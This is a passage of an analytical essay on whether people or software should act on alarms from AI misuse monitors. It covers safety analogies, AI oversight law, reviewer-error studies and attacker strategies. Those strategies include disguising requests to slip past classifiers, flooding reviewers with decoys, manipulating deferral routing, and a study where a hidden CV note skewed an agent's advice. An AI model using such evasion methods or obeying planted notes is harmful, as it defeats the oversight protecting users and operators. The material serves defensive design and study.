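Nuclear reactors use something close to pause-first. When measurements such as pressure or power pass a set limit, the protection system shuts down the chain reaction without human approval, and people decide when to restart. Several separate instruments usually have to register the problem before a shutdown, which reduces false shutdowns without adding a human delay. Designers also build in a grace period, often 30 minutes, during which the plant must stay safe even if the operators do nothing, so that they have time to understand the situation before they need to act.

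A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after a shutdown because its fuel continues to produce heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down and emergency cooling started automatically, but the plant operators misread the situation and cut the cooling back, and the reactor suffered a partial meltdown. An AI operator that lets staff lift a pause faces a similar risk if they do so before they know what happened.

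During an aircraft take-off, the right arrangement between pilot and automation can change within seconds. Inagaki analysed what should happen when an alert indicates an engine failure as the aircraft accelerates along the runway. The standard rule is to abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. The sensor may also be wrong, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

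Inagaki used a probability model to compare the expected losses, and concluded in 2000 that the pilot should decide whether to stop the take-off when the speed is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. This fits the inequality, because hesitation does little harm at low speed and a great deal near V1. But a take-off has no harmless pause, since stopping too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Designers delay some alarms for this reason. Inagaki's example is a fire bell that stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1.

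He also considered whether better displays could let pilots keep the decision. Pilots have to interpret an "engine failure" message, which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. He suggested displaying "go" or "abort" instead. In his experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could switch between pilot and computer. This suggests that a clearer alarm screen will help a person reviewing an AI system's alarms but may not make up for having too little time.

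Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) made a related comparison for cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. A warning to brake works like confirm-first, because it prevents an accident only if the driver responds. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver, so it prevents at least as many accidents. Both designs have the same false alarm rate, but an unnecessary warning is a nuisance, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more information could reduce false alarms, but it leaves a warned driver less time to respond.

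In driving-simulator experiments with Itoh and Nagai, Inagaki found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested a softer version that stiffens the steering wheel but lets a determined driver turn it. This suits an honest driver who has information the computer lacks, but it would be a poor way to stop an attacker, who would turn the wheel harder.

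Stock exchanges pause trading automatically when prices fall sharply. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The exchanges used these halts four times in March 2020. After a 15-minute halt, trading resumes whether or not anyone has found out why prices fell. Resuming by default makes sense because the halt is meant to give traders time to think and a long closure is expensive. It would be a bad default for a suspected theft, which could continue after the 15 minutes.

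Market halts also show that people react to the stopping rule. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, and regulators then withdrew it. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. If so, the rule helped cause the falls that triggered it. The inequality leaves out this possibility because it treats *p*, *L* and *H* as fixed.

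Nuclear early warning is the clearest case for having a person confirm a warning before responding. In November 1979, data from a training exercise reached live American warning computers and appeared as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. In both cases, officers compared the warning with readings from satellites and radars and found no attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five.

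A mistaken nuclear strike would be irreversible, and real attacks are so rare that almost any alarm is likely to be false. American forces still took reversible steps while they waited. Fighters took off during an alarm in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines during another in 1980. An adversary who saw these steps might have taken them for preparations to attack. Missile submarines make waiting less dangerous, because they could still retaliate after a first strike.

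The three cases show people correctly dismissing false alarms, but those people never faced a real attack, so the cases don't show whether they would recognise one. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could check independent sensors, but a reviewer of a suspicious chatbot conversation may have nothing comparable.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. It doesn't require overseers to confirm every automatic stop. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, policing and critical infrastructure, and does not include an AI company's misuse monitor as such.

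The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is confirm-first with two reviewers, and it suits decisions such as an arrest. If each reviewer upholds 90% of correct matches and 5% of wrong ones, as assumed earlier, and their mistakes are independent, both would uphold 81% of correct matches and 0.25% of wrong ones. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

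These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under the amending text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

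The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut down their models. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Government rule-makers would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version, and the risk that a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. Milder measures lower *H*, which makes it easier to justify acting early.

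The bill's emergency power starts with human confirmation. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining, in consultation with two other senior officials, that a serious incident had occurred. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so this process could be far too slow for an attack that takes minutes. A company could still stop its own model sooner.

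Once the Secretary issued an order, the default would favour the stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, making it possible to restore the model later. This default could be harmful if the order were a mistake. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model, and asks whether the supplier or the customer should have the authority to order one.

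Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends human oversight of higher-risk activity, with named people responsible for an agent's operations and able to intervene. It also recommends that organisations be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the systems that run its model. The advice is not law, and organisations can decide whether a person or software should trigger the halt.

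The NCSC had also contributed to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to Information Security Buzz, the guidance advises organisations to start with low-risk uses and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. An organisation that follows this advice can pause an agent on weaker evidence, because a mistaken pause will do less harm.

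## Theory: how an attacker who can test the classifier changes the value of review

In the worked example, the classifier caught 95% of attacks at its sensitive threshold, whatever the attackers did. Real attackers adapt, and can open an account, try different requests and keep using the ones that get through. Some instead aim to exhaust the reviewers or get innocent people halted. Review is worth much less against some of these tactics and more against others.

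### Attacks that raise no alarm

Suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests so well that the classifier catches only 5% of them. An automatic system then stops 5 attacks in 100. A confirm-first system stops 4.5 on average, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 5, because the classifier never flags the other 95 for review.

Reviewers also make a lower threshold practical, which caught 25 more attacks in the worked example. But an attacker who can test the system will keep disguising a request until it scores below the new threshold too. This takes more work, and a heavily disguised request may get a less useful answer, but the operator can't count on catching those 25 attacks.

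Reviewers can also read a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm. Disguising an attack doesn't keep it out of this sample, because selection doesn't depend on the classifier's score. But reading even 0.1% of the unflagged traffic adds about 1,000 reviews a day, which would take 21 people at ten minutes each. If all 100 daily attacks went unflagged, the reviewers would recognise one about every 11 days. If they also mistook 5% of the harmless requests they read for attacks, they would halt about 50 innocent users a day, although they would presumably make fewer mistakes with ordinary requests than with false alarms.

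Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual attacks. It is more useful for discovering new disguises, since engineers can use one example to retrain the classifier against other attacks that use the same disguise.

Some services have an easier way to find missed attacks. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes software that checked 25 billion user actions a day for spam, stolen accounts and other abuse. Recipients of spam could report it, which helped Facebook find what its classifiers had missed. When someone misuses a chatbot, there is usually no recipient who could report it, at least until the person uses the answer to harm someone.

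### Fifty attempts from one account

A 5% detection rate sounds hopeless, but many attackers need more than one answer. Suppose the service combines confirm-first with the 0.1% sample. The chance of catching one attempt is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.90 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

If one catch closes the account and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching the attacker within 50 attempts is

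1 − (1 − 0.046)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

The table compares this with two simpler systems. Its last column shows how many harmless users would lose their accounts over 50 requests, assuming the sensitive threshold's false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a reviewer who wrongly upholds 5% of false alarms.

| System | Attackers caught, independent attempts | Attackers caught, one disguise reused | Harmless users who lose accounts |
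|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 92% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Confirm-first | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Confirm-first with sampling | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

Confirmation looks much better when the attacker sends many requests than it did for single requests. Each request is another chance for the attacker to make a mistake, so a reviewer who misses one real alarm in ten lowers the catch rate by only about two percentage points. Harmless users also send many requests, and a system that automatically closed accounts after one alarm would wrongly close nearly one in twenty of these users' accounts. The reviewer prevents about 95% of those closures.

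The third column shows how much the results depend on the attempts being independent. An attacker who finds a disguise that works will probably reuse it. In the extreme case, 5% of attackers have a disguise that always fails and 95% have one that always works, so 50 attempts are no more likely to raise an alarm than one. Sampling then raises the catch rate from 5% to 9%, whereas it adds less than half a percentage point when the attempts are independent. Real attackers presumably fall between these two cases.

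The calculation also assumes that closing an account stops the person who used it. With a 4.6% chance of being caught on each attempt, an attacker gets about 21 successful answers before the first catch. Someone who needs 200 answers would lose nine or ten accounts. Replacing them would take less than an hour if a new account takes five minutes to open, or about a month if identity checks make each replacement take three days.

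Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count bans in this way, as time the attacker loses. They imagine a developer who hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Real bans would slow the test and make its results erratic, so the developer tells the team when they would have been banned and adds the lost time to their score. A second team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add. The developer can then estimate whether a novice would give up.

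The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe uses software to immediately block harmful requests and answers, suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, and ban it if they continue after a warning. A person reviews the record only when it is serious enough to report to the authorities. This fits the two-threshold policy, since a report is the hardest of these responses to undo.

They admit that the method works badly when a few requests can cause serious harm. If the attacker needs only one answer, the protection is the 4.6%, and closing the account afterwards doesn't undo the answer already given.

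### What an attacker learns from a block

Blocking a harmful request instantly prevents the harm it would cause, but also shows the attacker immediately that it failed. Suppose the attacker disguises the request in a new way every minute, and each disguise has a 5% chance of getting through. The attacker will need 20 tries on average, and will probably succeed before a reviewer with an hour's backlog opens the first alarm. Waiting for a person to confirm each alarm is therefore a weak defence against probing at this speed. The service should suspend the account automatically after several blocks in a few minutes.

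Delay can also work in the operator's favour. Companies that run online games often ban cheaters in waves, recording each account when their software detects a cheat and then banning many accounts together weeks later. The games company Valve has long delayed bans from its anti-cheat system. By the time the bans arrive, the makers of the cheat may have released several new versions, and they cannot easily tell which one the company detected or how. The drawback is that honest players keep losing to cheaters until the bans arrive.

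Stein and colleagues describe this kind of contest as a cycle. An attack runs unnoticed, the defender detects it and prepares a response, the response works for a while, and then the attacker notices and changes the attack. The defender wants to shorten the first two stages and lengthen the last two. If each cycle has *E* days in which the attack does harm and *A* days in which it doesn't, the share of time in which it does harm is

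*E* ÷ (*E* + *A*).

Suppose the operator responds after one day and attackers need two days to find a way around the response, so the attack does harm a third of the time. If the operator waits seven more days to hide what it detected, *E* rises to eight days, and the share stays at a third only if attackers then take 16 days to adapt. Delay helps only if it slows the attackers' adaptation by a larger factor than it lengthens the attack. That is plausible for cheats that programmers have to rewrite, but much less so for a disguise someone can change in a minute.

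Facebook stopped suspected phishing messages while hiding its response from the sender. The sender could still see the messages, but Stein and colleagues note that nobody else could, so the sender could not easily tell that anything was wrong. A chatbot can't copy this directly, because the person asking also receives the answer. It could give suspected attackers a deliberately useless answer, but an innocent customer flagged by mistake would then get bad advice without knowing there was a decision to appeal.

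Facebook also chose features that were hard for attackers to change. When attackers varied their wording, the software relied more on the network addresses their messages came from. An AI service could give more weight to an account's payment history or its links to banned accounts than to the words of a single request. Reviewers need that information too, because a reworded message can seem innocent to a person.

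Stein and colleagues argue for responding quickly rather than waiting for a more accurate verdict. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They plot one phishing attack that took over accounts for hours before the software detected it in the eighth hour. Each of those accounts could send more messages, so each hour of delay did more harm than the last. The argument for speed is weaker for the many kinds of AI misuse that don't spread like this. Facebook employees wrote the paper about their own system, and it doesn't compare hidden responses with visible ones in a trial.

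An AI service can block a dangerous answer immediately but delay the decision whether to close the account, which may rest on weeks of activity. The attacker still learns that one request failed, but not which requests led to the closure.

### Four thousand decoys

The earlier example with too few reviewers had 1,095 alarms a day, 95 of them real, and capacity for 200 reviews. Suppose an attacker adds 4,000 decoys, which are harmless requests designed to raise alarms. If reviewers take alarms in random order, they open 3.9% of them, including about four real ones, and uphold three of those four. Without the decoys, they would have upheld about 16.

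Under confirm-first, when decoys overload the reviewers, the flagged attacks they haven't reviewed continue. Engineers call this failing open, because the overloaded safeguard lets through whatever it can't check. The attacker can cause this without fooling any reviewer, by making each decoy take as long to dismiss as a real alarm takes to confirm.

Under pause-first, all 95 flagged attacks stop and stay stopped while the queue grows. If the decoys come from the attacker's own accounts, flooding achieves little, since pausing those accounts harms nobody. But it does hurt the innocent users behind the 1,000 ordinary false alarms, whose chance of a review that day falls from 18% to 4%. If enough of them complain, the operator may lift pauses in bulk, which would also release the attacks.

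The danger is greater if the attacker can make other people's activity look suspicious, because pause-first then lets the attacker shut down legitimate use without a real attack. In the previous section's figures, an unanswered real alarm does 10,000 units of damage under confirm-first, and an unanswered false alarm does 100 units under pause-first. At those rates, 95 unanswered real alarms do as much damage as 9,500 unanswered false ones. The service already raises 1,000 false alarms, so pause-first does more damage than confirm-first once an attacker can trigger more than about 8,500 extra alarms a day against innocent users.

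Grouping related alarms is a partial remedy. If the 4,000 decoys come from 40 accounts, software can present them as 40 cases, and reviewers can again open about 18% of the queue. The attacker can respond by using 4,000 accounts, at a cost that depends on the identity checks. Grouping by account doesn't help when each decoy involves a different innocent person.

Flooding may also make reviewers less accurate on the alarms they do open. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most methods for dividing cases between software and people assume that the people's reliability stays constant. Their method predicts a person's reliability from their recent results and assigns cases accordingly. It did better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection when reliability changed over time, though no attacker caused those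 changes. If an operator used this method during a flood, it might correctly send fewer cases to tired reviewers and so leave more decisions to the classifier, which the attacker already knows how to fool.

### Why review should be hard to predict

Opening the highest-scoring alarms first is sensible when reviewers are scarce and attackers cannot react, because it recovers most of the lost detections. But with 200 reviews a day, the team never opens the other 895 alarms, and an attacker who learns the rule can keep every request's score low enough that its alarm is never reviewed.

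The team could instead review the 170 alarms above the strict threshold and 30 chosen at random from the remaining 925. An attack among those 925 then has about a 3% chance of being reviewed. If an account is closed after its first upheld alarm, an attacker who raises 50 alarms in this group has a 77% chance of being caught.

Researchers study this problem as a game in which the defender chooses a review policy and the attacker responds to it. Suppose two types of alarm each arrive 200 times a day, and the team can review only 200 of these 400 alarms a day. An undetected attack of type A does 1 unit of damage, and one of type B does 3. For simplicity, assume that every attack raises an alarm and that reviewers recognise an attack whenever they review its alarm.

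If the team always reviews type B, the attacker uses type A and does 1 unit of damage. If it always reviews type A, the attacker uses type B and does 3. If it tosses a coin each morning, type B goes unreviewed half the time, so the attacker uses it and does 1.5 units on average. The best policy makes both types equally attractive to the attacker. If *q* is the probability of reviewing type B, this requires

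3(1 − *q*) = *q*, so *q* = 0.75.

Either attack then does 0.75 units of damage on average, which is less than under any fixed rule. The attacker can know the policy exactly and still not know what the team will review on a given day. The team gets the same result if it reviews 150 randomly chosen alarms of type B and 50 of type A every day.

Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) worked out the general version in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. Alarms of each type arrive in varying numbers, take different amounts of time to investigate, and may come from several kinds of attack. The defender chooses an order for investigating the types, or assigns probabilities to several orders, and stops when time runs out. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses the most profitable attack. Finding the best policy is computationally hard because the number of possible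 orders grows very quickly with the number of alarm types. With seven types, the exact calculation took over nine minutes on average, while their shortcut took less than 17 seconds and came close to the same result.

They also used a week of logs from an American medical centre, where software looked for staff opening patients' records without good reason. It raised an alarm if, for example, the employee and the patient had the same surname or lived within a quarter of a mile of each other. In five weekdays it raised 863,989 alarms. Even without an attacker flooding the system, the hospital's reviewers had more alarms than they could check.

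Laszka and colleagues limited that test to three departments and 12 patients so that they could calculate the exact optimum. They compared their shortcut with that optimum rather than with a fixed order, so the test doesn't measure how much a hospital would gain from random review.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) did make that comparison in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. Their simulated attacker was stronger and could see which earlier alarms the defender had investigated, then adjust its attacks from one period to the next. They trained one program to choose alarms for review and another to choose attacks, each learning the best reply to the other. They repeated this until they had a mixture of review policies that the attacker could do little to exploit.

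In one test, the alarms came from Suricata, a widely used program for detecting network break-ins. Ordinary activity caused more than 90,000 false alarms every half hour, and in the main comparison the defender could investigate 1,000. Their policy did about 50% better than dividing the investigations evenly among alarm types. Even division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities, because those priorities let the attacker choose attacks whose alarms the defender rarely investigated. In a second test, on credit card fraud, their policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%.

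It also worked nearly as well when the defender over- or underestimated how many attacks the attacker could carry out, with losses only about 5% higher. This is useful because an AI company can rarely know that number. But Tong and colleagues simulated all the attackers, and multiplied the false alarms from ten computers by 100 to represent a larger network. They also assumed that an attack fails whenever the defender investigates an alarm it triggered in time. If the reviewer missed 10% of real alarms, the benefits would be somewhat smaller.

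Random review may also deter people. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which studies audits of database access, models would-be violators who weigh the possible gain against the chance and consequences of detection, and who may decide not to try. A 3% chance of detection might deter a hospital employee who could lose their career, but someone using a stolen account has less reason to care.

An operator may find it hard to explain to a victim why reviewers opened a randomly chosen alarm while an obvious threat waited. A sensible compromise is to handle the clearest cases by rule and choose randomly among the rest. Tong and colleagues did something similar by always investigating the types of alarm that harmless activity never triggered.

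### Attacks on the rule that chooses the reviewer

Under a two-threshold policy, software decides which cases a person sees, so an attacker can also target that decision. An attacker who can't fool the reviewer may be able to keep the case from reaching them, or get it sent to a reviewer who is easier to fool.

Researchers call the general method learning to defer. A program learns from past cases which decision-maker is likely to do best on each new one, and sends the case either to a model or to one of several experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an attacker makes small changes to the input to influence this choice. The attack changes who gets the case, while the experts' answers stay the same.

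In the main experiment, the task was to sort pictures into 100 categories. There were three simulated experts. Two knew some of the categories, and the third knew only a few. An existing system of this kind was right 72.8% of the time without an attack. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when the attacker tried to send pictures to any unsuitable decision-maker, and to 13.4% when the attacker tried to send them to the third expert.

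Montreuil and colleagues then trained the routing program to handle such changes. Its accuracy was 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second. Without an attack, its accuracy was 67.0%, almost six percentage points lower than without this training. In another test, finding objects in photographs, the training lowered the score without an attack only slightly, from 44.4 to 43.9, and raised the score under the most damaging attack from 9.7 to 39.0.

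These percentages are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against a real alarm system, because the experts were simulated and the attacks used detailed knowledge of the routing program that an outside user would probably lack. But the experiments show that good experts are not enough if an attacker can influence who gets the case. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of weakness when one training process produces both the model that answers and the rule that decides when to defer. An attack on such a system can change both the answer and who gives it.

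In Azure's review process, a Microsoft employee may see a case when the automated reviewer is not confident enough. An attacker would therefore try to make the automated reviewer confident in a wrong decision, so that no person sees the case. An operator can limit this by also sending people a small random sample of the confident decisions, because the attacker cannot influence which ones are chosen.

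The same reasoning applies to differences between reviewers. If the night team has less experience, or the staff who handle one language have less time, an attacker who learns this will choose those hours or that language. The weakest team's rate then matters more than the average reviewer's 90%, and an operator who measures only the average may not notice the problem.

### Apple's plan to detect abuse images

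In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system combined several of the defences above against an attacker who creates false matches to frame someone or waste reviewers' time.

The phone would compute a short numerical fingerprint of each photo before uploading it and compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), Apple expected to require 30 matches before flagging an account for manual review. Apple's servers would then check the matching images with a second, independent fingerprint. If those fingerprints also matched, reviewers would see reduced versions of the images, and Apple would disable the account and make a report only if the reviewers confirmed the match.

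The threshold of 30 matches protects very well against accidents. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by chance. Someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of a single match, and the chance of 30 independent ones is practically zero. Apple said it might change the threshold but would always keep the risk of wrongly flagging an account under one in a trillion. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that outsiders didn't know what was in the 100.5 million photos Apple had tested, so they could not tell whether the error rate would be the same for everyone's pictures.

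An attacker, however, can create false matches deliberately. Someone who can make one harmless image match can make 30, but still has to get them into the victim's photo library. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of the fingerprint software from Apple's devices and produced harmless images that matched each other. Apple said the extracted version was not the final one.

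The second fingerprint was meant to stop such images. It would run only on Apple's servers, so an attacker could not test images against it on their own device. Any image that matched on both fingerprints would go to a human reviewer, who could see, for example, that an altered photo of a dog still showed a dog.

An attacker could have more success with legal pornography, which a reviewer might mistake for abuse, especially in a reduced image. If the attacker planted real abuse images, the reviewer would correctly confirm them and the innocent owner would still be reported. According to Apple's explanation, quoted by 9to5Mac, reviewers would confirm only that the matching images showed abuse, so they would not judge who had put them there.

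The threshold would also make it harder to flood reviewers with false matches. At 30 images per account, 4,000 false matches would produce at most 133 cases for review. But reviewers would never see an account with 29 known abuse images. An AI service faces the same choice if it waits for several alarms before acting on an account. With a 5% detection rate, requiring three alarms instead of one lowers the chance of flagging an attacker within 50 independent attempts from 92% to 46%. For a harmless user who sends 100 requests, it lowers the chance from about 10% to 0.015%. That last figure also assumes independence, but the novelist who writes about poison will raise many false alarms in a row.

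Most objections to Apple's plan concerned a more powerful adversary. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that governments would use the system for mass surveillance, for instance by making Apple search for political images. Schneier (2021), himself a critic, collected many of the objections in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*. Apple replied that adding other images to the database would achieve nothing unless someone also told the reviewers what to look for and forced them to report it. Apple also said, as quoted in *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*, that the technical design protected against malicious or coerced reviewers and that the reviewers protected against technical and human errors.

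That argument holds for an outsider who can manufacture images but has no power over Apple's staff. It is weaker for a government, which might be able to force changes to both the database and the reviewers' instructions, because two safeguards give much less protection when the same adversary can pressure both.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. Apple never deployed the system, so nobody knows how well its reviewers would have handled manufactured matches.

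## Experiments with people who judge alarms and approve actions

The worked example assumed a reviewer who upholds 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. In experiments, people often do much worse, especially when danger is rare or they are busy with something else. The largest recent experiment tested permission prompts, so its results apply only partly to confirm-first responses.

### One dangerous command in each session

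Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study the company used to support this change.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with its classifier's decisions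 on the same commands.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned testers at random to see the command early or late, so differences between testers may explain part of the drop, though fatigue or habit seems a more likely cause. Turan's simulated reviewer also got worse with each case, but its reliability never fell below 20%, and these testers started below that.

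Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier can block a command, together they stop 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. If both must object, they stop 137 (13.0%), slightly fewer than the testers alone.

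The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They caught six of the commands it missed, and would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Six is a small number, but the result fits the earlier concern that people and software tend to miss the same cases.

### What the study implies for confirm-first

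The 13.0% is only a rough guide to how a confirm-first system would perform, because the testers saw an ordinary permission prompt with no sign that a classifier had objected. A reviewer who knows there is an alarm has a reason to be suspicious and would probably look harder.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much warnings help people notice attacks. Its 303 participants worked with AI agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's hiring advice. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6% noticed an attack when they had seen a general notice at the start, compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious.

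If an alarm improved the Anthropic testers' performance by the same proportion, they would refuse about 42% of the commands the classifier blocks, and a confirm-first system would stop about 38% of all the dangerous commands. These estimates are very rough, because someone can notice something odd without refusing the command, and Li and colleagues report their group sizes inconsistently. A trained reviewer whose whole job is to judge alarms could do far better than 42%.

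The Anthropic study has other limits. The company ran it to evaluate its own product. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect.

A more serious problem is that the study doesn't compare false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Without knowing how many harmless commands the classifier and the people would each have blocked, we can't tell how much of the classifier's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from blocking more readily. People are certainly reluctant to block commands. Anthropic says users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

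Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is useful only if people review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

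### Why people miss rare dangers

The testers' task resembled airport screening, where almost every bag is safe. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

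*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. It used the same images under both conditions, to rule out the possibility that rare cases are just harder to recognise. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

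One explanation is that someone who has answered "nothing there" hundreds of times gives that answer faster out of habit, and may give it before they have finished looking. Clicking "approve" could become automatic in the same way. It also makes sense for people to demand more evidence for something they rarely see, but doing so makes them miss more real cases.

Extra time may not solve the problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older vigilance research used brief signals, which people could miss by looking away. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and an alarm likewise stays until the person judging it moves on.

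Confirm-first reviewers see real danger more often than people answering permission prompts. But at the worked example's sensitive threshold, only about 9% of alarms are real, compared with 41% at the strict one. That 9% is within the range where laboratory volunteers missed 40% of targets, so a sensitive threshold can make reviewers less accurate even when they have enough time for every alarm. If the reviewer missed 40% of real alarms, the sensitive confirm-first system would stop 57 attacks in 100, compared with 70 for the strict automatic system.

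For some security teams, real attacks are much rarer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The laboratory miss rates may not apply to these analysts, because reading logs is different from searching images, but the analysts have even less reason to expect that the next alert is real.

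### Following the computer when it is wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students for both kinds of automation bias in 1999, using a simulated flight task. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, they noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

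A medical experiment more closely resembles reviewing alarms. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for simulated patients, with correct computer support, incorrect support or no support. Correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on task difficulty and whether the students were interrupted. Incorrect support increased missed errors by 25% to 33%. The students also accepted false alerts in 52% to 66% of cases.

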